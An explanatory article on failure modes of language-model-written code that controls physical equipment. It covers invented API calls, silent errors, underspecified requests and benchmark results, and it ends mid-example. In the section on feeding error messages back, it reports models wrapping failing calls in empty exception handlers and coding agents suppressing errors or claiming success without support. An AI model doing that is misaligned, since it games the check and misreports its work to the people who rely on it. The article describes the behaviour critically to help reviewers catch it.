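# Failure modes when language models write code that drives physical equipment

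## How code written by a language model comes to move a machine

A large language model is a computer system that produces text, and the programs that control machines are text. A person can therefore describe a job in ordinary words to a model such as Claude or GPT and get back a program that moves a robot arm, measures out a reagent or opens a valve in a factory. Engineers have written such programs by hand for decades, but now the person who runs the program may not have written any of it and may not be able to read it.

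A wrong number in a robot program can drive a gripper into a bench or put a sample in the wrong tube. Unlike a wrong total from a spreadsheet script, these errors can't be undone by correcting the number and running the program again. The program also depends on facts that it does not contain, such as where a rack stands, which way a valve opens or how far a heavy arm travels before it stops. Engineers call the equipment and material that a control program acts on the *plant*. Much of the trouble with generated code comes from wrong assumptions about the plant.

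### From a request to a movement

Suppose a chemist types: "Pick up the vial in the rack and put it on the balance." A model might answer with a Python program that begins like this:

```
arm.move_to(x=0.40, y=0.10, z=0.25)
arm.move_to(x=0.40, y=0.10, z=0.12)
gripper.close(force=5)
arm.move_to(x=0.40, y=0.10, z=0.25)
```

The arm goes to a point above the vial, descends, grips and rises. The functions `move_to` and `close` belong to the equipment's *API* (application programming interface), the set of functions a program uses to control a device or software library. This API takes positions in metres from the arm's base, though nothing in the four lines shows that.

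A *driver* sits below the API and turns general commands into the signals a particular device accepts. It packs each target position into messages for the arm's controller, a computer in or beside the arm. The controller works out the angle each joint must take for the gripper to reach that position, plans a path and sets the current in each motor. The motors are the actuators, the parts that turn a signal into movement. Sensors in the joints measure the actual angles, and the controller corrects any difference from the planned angles hundreds of times a second.

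The model wrote none of that fast inner loop, which is usually the most dependable part of the chain. The loop will hold the gripper at a height of 0.12 metres very accurately whether or not a vial is there. Drones have the same layers. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes an AI-written drone control station that runs above firmware such as ArduPilot, which keeps the craft level and commands the motors directly. ArduPilot has about a million lines of code, and the paper treats generating such firmware from scratch as a larger project for which AI might not yet be ready.

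A *liquid handler*, a laboratory robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between containers, can make several movements in response to one short instruction. The call `pipette.transfer(50, reservoir["A1"], plate["B1"])` is an instruction to move fifty microlitres from a reservoir to one well of a plate. The driver expands it into a sequence: move over the reservoir, lower the tip, draw up the liquid, raise the tip, cross to the plate, and dispense. The controller uses a calibration table to convert the volume into a length of plunger travel, and the motors turn by the matching number of steps. If the reservoir is empty and the machine has no sensor for the liquid level, the tip draws air and the program still runs to the end.

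Factory machines mostly run on a *PLC* (programmable logic controller), an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches actuators. Its program does not start at the top and finish at the bottom as the chemist's does. The PLC reads all its inputs, runs the whole program, updates all its outputs and begins again, often within a few hundredths of a second. One such cycle is a *scan*. A request to fill a tank when an operator presses a button might produce this, in *Structured Text*, a text programming language for PLCs that the standard IEC 61131-3 defines:

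```
IF StartButton AND NOT TankFull THEN
    InletValve := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

The PLC copies the value of `InletValve` to an output terminal, and the voltage there opens the valve. The code compiles and the tank fills, but the tank then overflows because no line sets `InletValve` back to `FALSE`. When the level sensor detects a full tank, the PLC skips the assignment that sets the variable to `TRUE`. A PLC variable keeps its value from one scan to the next, so `InletValve` remains `TRUE` and the valve stays open.

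The overflowing tank and the empty reservoir are both *silent errors*, in which the program keeps running but does the wrong thing. A *loud error* stops the program or raises an alarm. Language models are known for the *invented call*, a call to a function, parameter or device that does not exist, which is often a loud error. If the model had written `arm.pick_up("vial")` for an arm whose API has no such function, Python would have halted at that line with an error message. A loud error can still cause harm. If the invented call comes after the gripper has closed, the program halts while the arm is holding the vial in the air.

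### Writing a program or giving commands one by one

In all these examples the model has finished its work before the machine moves. A model can also control a machine step by step, receiving a new camera image after each command and using it to choose the next. Gorpynich (2026), in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, connected Claude to a small Ryze Tello drone in this way. The commands are plain strings sent over Wi-Fi, such as `forward 50` or `cw 90` (turn clockwise by ninety degrees). The drone returns `ok` or `error` and reports its height, heading, battery charge and temperature ten times a second. It has a forward camera and a downward height sensor but cannot sense obstacles, so an `ok` does not show that the path is clear. The control code never resends a movement command, because a repeated `forward 50` could move the drone twice.

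The obvious weakness of this arrangement is speed. Real-time control of a legged robot's joints requires roughly 83 commands a second, according to *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic. Working without extended reasoning, the models issued one every two and a half to five seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulator between commands to see what the models could do without time pressure. The results were still poor. When the models directed a simulated robot arm movement by movement through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, the best model completed 5.5% of the tasks and several completed none.

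Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 lagged far behind the best models when they set the motor forces of a simulated four-legged robot directly, but the Python controllers they wrote kept it balanced about as well as the best models' controllers did. A controller program keeps reading the sensors and reacting at the computer's own speed long after the model has finished writing it. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from a collapsed pose by any method. Models were better at moving robots around when a pretrained walking controller handled the legs and the models chose only speed and direction.

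Writing a program in advance is no advantage if it then runs without sensor feedback. Berman and colleagues also gave models a map of a hallway and asked them to list every movement in advance, without a camera. Practice runs helped on an easy L-shaped course. On a longer course, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after twenty practice runs. Small errors in distance and angle add up in a list of moves because nothing corrects them, even though the list may look much like a program that reads sensors.

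For someone who must approve the code, the greater difference is that a finished program can be read, tested and simulated before anything moves. When the model gives commands one at a time, a reviewer can inspect only the next command. In the researchers' trials on a real robot dog, this left little time to catch mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 treated a small trash can as safely to the left when it was directly in front, and the dog caught a leg in it and dragged it a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered toward a table that was actually a reflection in a glass door. A person stopped the robot both times.

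The two arrangements often mix. An AI agent may write a program, run it, read the output and revise it, many times in an hour. Each version is still a program that someone could examine before it runs.

### Project Fetch: a robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment that tested how much Claude helps people without extensive robotics experience work with a robot. Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team had to make a four-legged robot bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass, first with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then through their own control program, and finally with no human steering.

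The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its largest advantage came at the start, when the teams had to connect a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and some of the information about them online is wrong. The team without Claude rejected the easiest method because of one of these false claims, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

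The team without Claude was still struggling to connect when the other team's robot walked towards their table. Anthropic attributes this to a human arithmetic error. The team with Claude, using a control program largely written by Claude, had instructed the robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, without realising that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it damaged anything or hurt anyone. No function was missing, the motors worked properly, and there is no sign that Claude's code contained a mistake.

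Two less dramatic errors from the same day are more like the ones later users will meet. In one, the program that plotted the robot's position worked, but with flipped coordinates. The team abandoned it for a different approach. When that failed, the team went back and fixed the original. In the other, the team trained its ball detector to recognise green balls, because its ball was green. The detector worked well in testing but faltered when the ball lay on green fake grass. Anthropic again attributes this to the people, who had told the detector to look for green balls specifically, which may have been the wrong level of detail for defining the target.

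The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code as the team without it, though some of that code was arguably a distraction. Participants on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better on a quiz about the robot's software library. Nobody gave the quiz, so the guess is untested, but a reviewer of generated code needs that knowledge of the library. The experiment was small, with two teams on a single day, and all the participants used Claude daily in their work.

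In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks without human programmers, in three separate trials. A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Claude Opus 4.1, which had helped the team in 2025, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck on the connection.

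| | Team without Claude (2025) | Team with Claude (2025) | Opus 4.7 alone (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that all completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| All five timed tasks | not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s (average) |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot retrieves ball on its own | no | no | no |

Much of the code worked on the first try. But the model defaulted to an outdated object-detection algorithm and then worked around it, which probably explains why one ball-detection trial took much longer than the others.

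The task in the last row of the table, retrieving the ball, still failed. Opus 4.7's program could position the robot behind the ball to knock it toward home, but it controlled the pushes badly. People using the handheld controller had managed the task after some practice by watching how the ball drifted after each command and adjusting the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience than the 2025 volunteers also wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think a current model could write such a program too, given more time and supporting software. The tasks that went well mostly end in a connection, a video stream or a box drawn around a ball, so a programmer can see at once whether the code works. Retrieval is different because it depends on how a light ball rolls after the robot bumps it, which the code can't account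 for unless someone measures it.

### Drones, a paintbrush and factory controllers

Project Pilot was a later, harder test. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on practical jobs, had models program a quadrotor drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs turned the task into a benchmark called Drone-Bench and ran it without giving Anthropic access.

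The benchmark has five parts. *Reconstruct* turns videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of obstacles. *Localize* matches the drone's current view against known images to find its place on the map. *Navigate* plans a route between rooms and flies it, correcting for imprecise controls on the way. *Detect* uses a reference photo to find a person in the video, and *Follow* keeps them centred and at a steady distance. Andon Labs' staff, who are not full-time roboticists, used coding agents to build a solution for comparison. A model passes a part if its code does at least as well as that solution in simulation.

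The benchmark deliberately tests how well models write programs. A reader commenting on the company's announcement of it, *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, asked whether such a rigid sequence was necessary. A reply apparently from Andon Labs argued against letting the model issue moves such as "go forward 3m" one at a time, because the drone became far too slow to follow anyone and the models were very bad at it.

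Claude Fable 5 did best of the fifteen models in the first round. It beat the baseline on every part except Reconstruct, where the top score was about 47% of the baseline. On the real drone, its code followed a person more closely than the reference solution did, but it could not get the drone from room to room. Errors in the reconstructed map carried over into localization and then into navigation, and the drone flew into a wall that the model had misidentified as a doorway.

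Fable 5 also did some checking of its own. In one run it used the grout lines on a tiled floor to estimate the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees. In another it built a rough simulation of the *Follow* task, which did not match the real test environment but still helped it catch some easy bugs before submitting.

Those results describe each model's best run out of ten. On average, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three of the five parts, and Anthropic estimates that models can do something consistently about six months after they can do it once. Someone who asks for a program and runs it on a real machine gets the result of a single run. The flights were also slow and took place in a single office with few people.

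The gap in Reconstruct had closed by 21 September 2026. *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass the benchmark. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the same model doing finer work. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy, and its painting was very good after five iterations. Repeated attempts do little harm in painting, but they can damage a machine tool or use up a patient's only blood sample.

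Siemens already sells a tool that generates control code for factories, the Eigen Engineering Agent. It writes PLC programs in ladder logic, a graphical language, and in SCL, Siemens' version of Structured Text. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, it also creates test routines, fixes compile errors and draws on the customer's existing project, including its function blocks and data types. Siemens says more than 100 companies in 19 countries use the tool, and reports that work goes two to five times faster with up to 80% better "overall solution quality". These figures come from the vendor, and the quality figure doesn't measure how often the code fails. Siemens expects engineers to review the output instead of building from scratch, so their checks matter more than when they wrote the code themselves.

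### Four questions to ask of a generated program

**Does the code run?** Errors at this stage include calls to functions that don't exist, missing libraries and wrong types. A compiler or a first execution catches many of them. The program for the overflowing tank passes this check.

A program can issue a valid command that differs from what the user meant, such as a transfer of 500 microlitres instead of 50. One way to find such an error is to compare the request with the program's *trace*, the time-ordered record of every command it issues or every output it sets. The robot dog's trace would have shown a speed of one metre per second for five seconds, which would alarm only a reader who also knew where the table was.

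A machine may not do what the code commands, because feet slip, valves stick and balls roll off course. A *closed-loop simulation* models how the physical system responds to commands and feeds simulated sensor readings back to the program, so some of these effects show up before any hardware moves. A *dry run* uses the real machine with the hazard removed, for example without a workpiece or with water in place of reagents.

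A program can do its job correctly and still injure someone who steps into the robot's path. A *software limit* is a bound on a command, such as a maximum speed or distance, enforced by software that the generated program cannot change. An *interlock* is a mechanism, usually separate from the control program, that prevents or stops a hazardous state. For example, opening a gate can cut the power to a robot's motors. An interlock is *fail-safe* if a fault, such as a cut wire or lost power, also leads to the safe state. In the warehouse, the organiser had to catch the robot to stop it.

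## Describing the task and the machine before code is written

A model writes a control program from the request and its training, and neither contains the position of a rack on a particular bench or the weight a particular arm can lift. Commands such as `move_to` require exact coordinates, so the model fills in plausible values. Someone reading `z=0.12` in the code can't tell whether the value was measured or guessed.

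### What the request has to contain

A request should describe the end state as well as the action. "Fill the tank when the operator presses the button" gives only the action. Adding "The job ends with the tank full and the inlet valve closed" makes the model more likely to write the line that was missing from the overflowing tank's program.

The program also needs the objects and their positions. *PRISM* (2026), a study of generated liquid-handler programs, tried open-ended prompts that gave high-level experimental goals and left out the volume of each component but still stated the layout of the robot's deck. A model can use chemistry to work out a sensible volume, but not to find out which slot holds the plate. If objects move between runs, a fresh measurement is better than a position written in the request. In *SOLVE* (2026), where an agent steers a robot through a few poses at a time,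 the prompts include the principle "Measure, do not guess", and the agent takes every target from points it picks out in the camera image.

Permitted ranges limit the numbers the model chooses itself, such as speed, force, volume and temperature. Without them, a reviewer has nothing to check the program against. A stated limit of three metres would have made the robot dog's five-metre walk an obvious violation.

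A program can carry out every movement correctly and still produce an unacceptable result. *AEGIS* (2026), a system for checking liquid-handler programs, uses 22 written rules about laboratory tests. One concerns PCR, which copies DNA until there is enough to detect. The rule requires a fresh pipette tip between every DNA sample and the control, which should contain no DNA. A program that reuses the tip delivers the right volumes to the right wells but ruins the test. Biologists learn this rule so early that they may not think to write it down.

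The last group is facts about the machine that can't be learned from code, such as payload, reach and accuracy. In *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote control code for a humanoid robot. The prompt gave the task, the robot's dimensions, including arm length, the available sensor readings, and the limits and coordinate frame of each command. This was not enough for lifting a box. The code often moved the hands straight to the width of the box without first moving them clear of its sides. One of the two motion controllers had a tracking error of 4 cm, so the hands pushed the box off its stand. The model's review of the attempt noted that the box went over but didn't link this to the path of the arms. Adding a short hint about the geometry raised the success rate of the best of ten generated programs from 24.9% to 72.3% in simulation.

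Machine facts change rarely, so a laboratory can keep them in a reference file for each device and attach it to every request.

### RoboInspector: sparse and detailed instructions compared

In *RoboInspector*, Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much the wording of a request matters. They used VoxPoser and Code as Policies, two systems in which a language model turns an instruction into Python for a robot arm. They tested 216 combinations of eight models, eight tasks and up to three versions of each instruction, with 168 in VoxPoser and 48 in Code as Policies. They ran each one 50 times, mostly in simulation.

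The least detailed version names an object and an action, as in "throw the rubbish". The next adds a purpose, as in "drop the rubbish into the bin". The most detailed also adds conditions, such as the space the arm can work in. The paper's example gives that space as (100, 100, 100) without a unit, so the model also has to infer the unit.

| Task in VoxPoser, average of eight models | Object and action | With purpose | With purpose and conditions |
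|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 69% | same wording | 84% |
| Put rubbish in a bin | 50% | 59% | 69% |
| Open a wine bottle | 14% | 18% | 27% |

Grasping improved by a similar amount in Code as Policies, from 67% to 80%. Results differed widely between models. On the wine bottle, GPT-4 went from 30% to 60%, while GPT-3.5-turbo went from 4% to 10%. The detailed instructions also told the model to say so when an object was out of reach. The researchers counted this reply as a success. The reply is right, but the last column therefore includes some attempts in which the arm did not complete the task.

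Ying and colleagues sorted the failures into four behaviours. *Nonsense* is output that breaks the required format or contains stray text. The prompt banned import statements and explanations because the system executed whatever came back. Written for the chemist's arm, such an output might begin:

```
Sure! Here is the code for your robot:
import numpy as np
arm.move_to(x=0.40, y=0.10, z=0.25)
```

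Python rejects the first line and reports an error, so the arm never moves. This error caused most of the failures of the two weakest models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen-turbo.

*Disorder* is a sequence of steps that makes no sense, although each step is valid:

```
gripper.close(force=5)                # holds the rubbish
gripper.open()
arm.move_to(x=0.10, y=0.45, z=0.25)   # above the bin
```

In the bin task, Disorder means that the gripper releases the rubbish before moving to the bin. This error spoiled 90 of the 400 attempts when the instruction was only "throw the rubbish", which gives a model little indication that the gripper should reach the bin before it opens. Stating the purpose cut the number to 24, and adding conditions did not reduce it further.

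*Infeasible* code asks for something the machine can't physically do:

```
arm.move_to(x=1.30, y=0.10, z=0.12)   # the arm reaches 0.70 m
```

The camera in these experiments could see farther than the arm could reach, and nothing checked the coordinates before the model used them. The arm went to the edge of its workspace and stayed there without finishing the command.

*Badpose* code brings the gripper to the right place at the wrong angle:

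```
arm.move_to(x=0.40, y=0.10, z=0.30)   # at the bottle cap
gripper.close(force=5)                # no line has set the gripper's angle
```

The gripper then knocks the bottle aside or damages it. Badpose accounted for 193 of the 330 failures on the wine bottle when the instruction included the purpose. The researchers attribute this to motion planning that treats both gripper and bottle as single points. More detail about the user's intention can't fix this. The request would have to specify the shape of the cap and the angle of approach, and the API would need a way to set that angle.

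They also tested a way to recover from failures. The robot stops and returns to its starting position, and a person saves the failed code. The model then rewrites the program from a new prompt that combines that code with the original instruction, the demonstration code and a description of the four behaviours with remedies. With sparse instructions, this raised the average success rate on every task, by up to 35%, in simulation and on a small real arm. The comparison was with first attempts, so part of the gain may come from having a second try. The method also requires a failure first, which would do more damage if the robot dropped a rack of samples than if it dropped rubbish on a table.

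### Whether newer models still need the detail

The models in RoboInspector date from about 2023 and 2024, so its success rates describe that generation. *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar question with DeepSeek v4 Pro, DeepSeek v4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B. The models wrote code that makes a group of robots respond to hand gestures, from prompts with high, medium or low detail. In 270 trials, the researchers compared the resulting movements with those of hand-written programs. Every program for simple motion passed, whatever the level of detail. Detail still mattered for programs that had to create a new formation, where the request left many choices open. These passed in about 92% of trials with high-detail prompts and 69% with medium or low detail.

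The strongest models may need less help if they can see the scene. *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that steered a simulated arm one pose at a time, without writing a program in advance. Detailed instructions with example positions raised the success rate from 62% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 68% to 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol did worse with them on two of the five tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed every trial of six tasks from a short prompt that gave only the task and the condition for success. It could look at the scene again before each move, which a finished program can do only if it has sensors to read. Camera images also don't show an arm's payload or the rule about fresh tips.

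Adding detail to a task description can even make the results worse. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which had models turn a task description into the formal model behind a humanoid's control policy, found that the coding agent Codex did substantially better with a sparse description than with a detailed one. With the sparse version, Codex succeeded in seven of ten trials, though GPT-5.2 failed all ten. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) found something similar in ordinary programming when they made problem descriptions vaguer, deleted single requirements or added typos. These changes mostly broke working programs when the descriptions were short, but fixed about as many programs as they broke when the descriptions were long and also had constraints, worked examples and input formats. In one case, a limit on the length of roads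 had led the model to choose the wrong algorithm. For a machine, these results favour giving an important fact twice, as a rule and as an example, and leaving out devices that the job doesn't use.

### Models guess more often than they ask

A model could ask about whatever is missing from the description. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), which describes an AI agent for laboratory automation, reports that the agent's main source of errors was making assumptions when it should have asked the scientist. In one procedure, it assumed that the balance did not need zeroing. The protocol's structure was valid, so a structural check would not have caught the mistake.

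*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this habit on 419 ordinary programming tasks, each with one to three necessary details deleted. The models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could ask one question at a time before writing code. Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per task, about 1.4 too few. Even with the chance to ask, the models' success rates were 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points lower than with complete descriptions. In the runs without extended reasoning, three of five models asked about missing units in two thirds of cases, but three never asked about a missing order of operations. An instruction to ask questions is worth including in a request, but the request may still be incomplete if the model asks none.

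Comparing several programs written from the same request gives a better warning of ambiguity than asking the model directly. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, tested older models on ordinary functions. On one set of tasks, ambiguous wording raised the share of pairs of GPT-4 programs that disagreed from 14% to 28%. When the models were asked whether a request was ambiguous, about half of the requests they flagged were clear. With machine code, a reviewer can compare the programs' traces. If one program carries a rack at 0.25 metres and another at 0.40, the request probably didn't specify the height.

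### A request to move a rack, before and after

Suppose the chemist now types: "Move the sample rack to the shaker." The model has the horizontal positions of both from an earlier program, and writes:

```
arm.move_to(x=0.40, y=0.10, z=0.25)   # above the rack
arm.move_to(x=0.40, y=0.10, z=0.05)
gripper.close(force=40)
arm.move_to(x=0.40, y=0.10, z=0.25)
arm.move_to(x=0.10, y=0.45, z=0.25)   # above the shaker
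arm.move_to(x=0.10, y=0.45, z=0.05)
gripper.open()
```

The code is tidy, and every function in it exists. It also answers six questions that the chemist never addressed.

| Question left open | Answer built into the program | The actual bench |
|---|---|---|
| What stands between rack and shaker? | Nothing tall | A balance 0.30 m high |
| How high is the shaker's platform? | Level with the bench | 0.12 m above the bench |
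| How hard may the gripper squeeze? | 40 newtons | The rack cracks above 30 |
| Does speed matter? | No | The tubes are open and full |
| Did the gripper catch the rack? | Yes | The program never checks |
| Is the shaker still? | Yes | It may be running |

On this bench the rack hits the balance. If the balance were gone, the last descent would try to push the rack twelve centimetres into the shaker. A request that settles all six questions is much longer:

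```
GOAL     Rack A stands upright on the shaker platform with all its tubes.
         The gripper is open and empty at z=0.40.
UNITS    Metres, kilograms, newtons, metres per second.
         Origin at the arm's base, level with the bench.
         x forward, y to the left, z up. Positions refer to the fingertips.
OBJECTS  Rack A: centre x=0.40, y=0.10, standing on the bench.
         0.08 wide along x; 0.8 kg; tubes open and full.
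         Grip it across the width, 0.05 above its underside.
         Shaker platform: centre x=0.10, y=0.45, surface at z=0.12.
         Balance: between rack and shaker, top at z=0.30.
RANGES   Grip force 15 to 25. Speed with the rack: 0.10 or less.
NEVER    Tilt or turn the rack. Move it sideways below z=0.40.
         Let go of it anywhere except on the platform.
MACHINE  Reach 0.70 from the origin. Payload 1.5, including the
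         0.4 kg gripper. Gripper opens to 0.10.
         move_to travels in a straight line and accepts speed=.
         gripper.width() and shaker.speed() return current readings.
CHECKS   Do not start unless the gripper is empty and the shaker's speed is 0.
         If the width after closing is below 0.07, stop before lifting.
         If it changes during the move, stop, keep hold and call the operator.
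MISSING  If you need a value that is not here, ask. Do not choose one.
```

A reviewer can now check the program against numbers. The rack and gripper together weigh 1.2 kg, which is within the payload limit. The highest point above the shaker is about 0.61 metres from the origin, which is within reach. The gripper should release the rack with its fingertips at a height of 0.17 metres (the platform's 0.12 plus the grip height of 0.05), so a final `z=0.05` is wrong.

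### Complete descriptions that people and models misread

One task in the VIA experiments was to open the middle of three drawers. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes opened the wrong one, even with detailed instructions written by a person. An observer notices this mistake immediately, but other misreadings are harder to notice because the reviewer makes them too.

For example, in the arm's controller, "y to the left" in the rewritten request means the arm's own left. If the person who measured the bench stood facing the arm and used their own left, the shaker is actually at y=-0.45, and the program will carry the rack to the opposite side. A reviewer standing in the same spot would see the shaker on the left, as the request says, and approve the program. Checking the program against the request line by line won't reveal the error, because the two agree.

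Yang and colleagues suggest having the model restate the requirement and explain its assumptions before anyone uses the code. This helps most when someone who did not write the request checks the restatement against the physical bench. Tests that the same model writes from the same request can repeat an error in the code, so the first check to expose it may be a separately built simulation of the plant, like those in *PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark for generated PLC programs.

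## Checking that the functions called exist and do what the code expects

Even a complete request rarely gives every command's exact name. The model has to turn "stop heating" into a call that the machine's API accepts, and it may have been trained on few examples of that API. Most of the wrong calls below are for a heater-shaker, a hot plate that also shakes samples. It is made by Opentrons, whose liquid handlers run Python programs.

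### Four kinds of wrong call

The simplest error is an invented call:

```
hs_mod.turn_off()                    # no such function
```

The module has separate functions for stopping the heater and the shaker, `deactivate_heater()` and `deactivate_shaker()`.

A program can also call a real function with the wrong parameters:

```
hs_mod.deactivate_heater(delay=300)                  # takes no parameters
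pipette.transfer(50, plate["B1"], reservoir["A1"])   # source and destination swapped
```

The first line raises an error. The second runs without one, so the robot moves liquid from the sample plate into the reservoir and contaminates the whole stock.

Sometimes the function exists and the parameters are valid, but the function does something other than the code expects:

```
hs_mod.deactivate_heater()           # expected to cool the plate
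protocol.pause("Remove the plate")
```

This function only switches the heater off. The module has no active cooling, and Opentrons warns that its surfaces can reach 95 °C and cause burns. The program therefore prompts someone to pick up a plate that may still be hot.

Finally, a call may belong to another version of the API:

```
module = modules.load("tempdeck", 4)                          # version 1
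module = protocol.load_module("temperature module gen2", 4)   # version 2
```

Opentrons has ended support for version 1 of its API, but old programs remain online for models to learn from. Within version 2, each program declares an API level that determines which functions it can call. For example, it must declare at least level 2.13 to call the heater-shaker's functions. A current example for the newer Flex robot declares level 2.29. The older OT-2 will never support levels above 2.28, so a program that copies the example's declaration can't run on it.

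PLC manufacturers have their own dialects of Structured Text. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025) gives the example of a timer written for Siemens' software that will not compile for a Mitsubishi Electric iQ-R controller. The failed compilation exposes that error. Errors with counters are easier to miss because counters look portable, but the rules for resetting them differ between manufacturers.

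### Why device libraries invite these errors

A model that has seen a function called thousands of times will usually get the name right. With a rare library, it tends to write the name a similar function would have in other libraries, such as `turn_off`. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* that fabricated code is more likely with private codebases and proprietary APIs, which the model has seen little of.

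Manufacturers treat their industrial control programs as trade secrets, so few appear on the public sites that supply training data. Mitsubishi Electric's documentation is thousands of pages long, and Kersting and colleagues found that its short descriptions often don't distinguish similar instructions. For example, `ZPUSHP` is `ZPUSH` with a final P, which means that the instruction runs only at the moment its input switches on.

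Opentrons is close to the best case for a language model because it has a public API, good documentation and many example programs in a popular language. Most of the published tests on liquid handlers use its robots, so their results may overstate how well models would do on an instrument with a private manual.

### How often each error turns up

The best counts come from ordinary software. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems that developers attributed to AI-written code into 87 types. It draws on 230 corrections in public code repositories, 453 exchanges in which a developer or ChatGPT acknowledged a mistake, and interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools.

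| Error | Repository corrections | ChatGPT exchanges | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function or attribute doesn't exist | 15 | 47 | 6 |
| Wrong function for the job | 8 | 23 | 5 |
| Right function, wrong parameters | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong library version or incompatible dependency | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The first row adds up to 68, although the paper's text gives 69. Invented functions are the most common of the four, but most of these cases come from conversations, where the developer could reject the code before using it. Half of the wrong-parameter cases come from repositories, where someone had already accepted the code. This is weak evidence that wrong parameters are harder to notice, because the researchers chose the two samples differently. The study could also count only the errors that somebody noticed.

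In one example, a program meant to detect the Caps Lock key called `keyboard.is_pressed(20)`, but in that library 20 is the code for the letter T. Tufano and colleagues suggest that such errors may come from mixing the conventions of similar libraries. The same mistake would be easy to make with a valve number or motor channel, and the code would still look correct.

### Sending error messages back to the model

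When code fails with an error message, the usual repair is to give the message to the model and ask for a new version. Inagaki, Kato and colleagues tried this in *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for programs that would make the OT-2, a pipetting robot, replace the liquid around cultured cells. Opentrons' simulator ran each program, and the model had up to five attempts.

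| Model and instructions | Ran on first attempt | Ran within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 13 of 22 | 21 of 22 |
| GPT-4, goal only | 3 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5, goal only | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The researchers separated Python errors, such as bad syntax or an undefined name, from errors raised by Opentrons' software. The Opentrons errors included a mismatched API version, a program without the required structure, and a valid program for a procedure the robot couldn't carry out. Four of GPT-3.5's ten first attempts at the step-by-step task failed on the API version, while none of GPT-4's did. Both models are now old, but the categories are still useful because each kind of error needs a different fix.

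The study also found a weakness in the method. When the researchers tried a longer procedure, the final program ran without errors, but on close reading it had merely avoided the errors and did not carry out the experiment. A model that only has to make the error message disappear can write this:

```
try:
    hs_mod.shake(500)                # no such function
except AttributeError:
    pass
```

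Python now ignores the invented call and continues, so the sample is never shaken and no error is reported. Coding agents still do this. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studied 547 reported safety failures of AI coding tools and found that agents often suppressed errors or claimed success without support when they could not complete a task. After a repair, a reviewer should search for `except` blocks that do nothing and check that every requested step still appears in the trace.

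A newer test had a better outcome. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini-high to program an Opentrons Flex to carry out a standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA. The model received the instructions for a commercial kit, webcam photographs of the robot's deck, the contents of the wells and the starting concentrations, but had to work out the volumes itself. A person tried to load each program and, if it failed to compile, returned the exact error message to the model. Once a program compiled, the robot ran it without further changes.

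Most of the errors were in the exact names of labware, such as a particular brand of 96-well plate, or in commands for the gripper. The model consistently fixed these after seeing the error message once. All three programs then ran without faults and produced the intended DNA, which the researchers confirmed by sequencing. Three runs of one procedure are a small sample, and this robot is unusually well documented.

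The real runs went better than the benchmark's simulated version. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model in the simulated version could use the simulator but did not always check its work thoroughly. If they are right, a laboratory should require the check instead of leaving it to the model.

### When an invented call leaves the heater on

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison argues that people worry too much about calls to functions that don't exist. He points out that such a call causes an error as soon as someone runs the code, who can then fix it or give the error message to the model. He thinks the real danger is code that runs but does the wrong thing. Good variable names and convincing comments make such code look trustworthy, so he insists that people run it and watch it work.

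For ordinary software this is sound. On a machine, though, the lines before the error have already had physical effects. Suppose a model writes this program to warm a sample for ten minutes:

```
heater.set_temperature(celsius=80)                   # waits until the plate is hot
pipette.transfer(50, reservoir["A1"], plate["B1"])   # adds the reagent
heater.hold(minutes=10)                              # no such function
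heater.deactivate()
```

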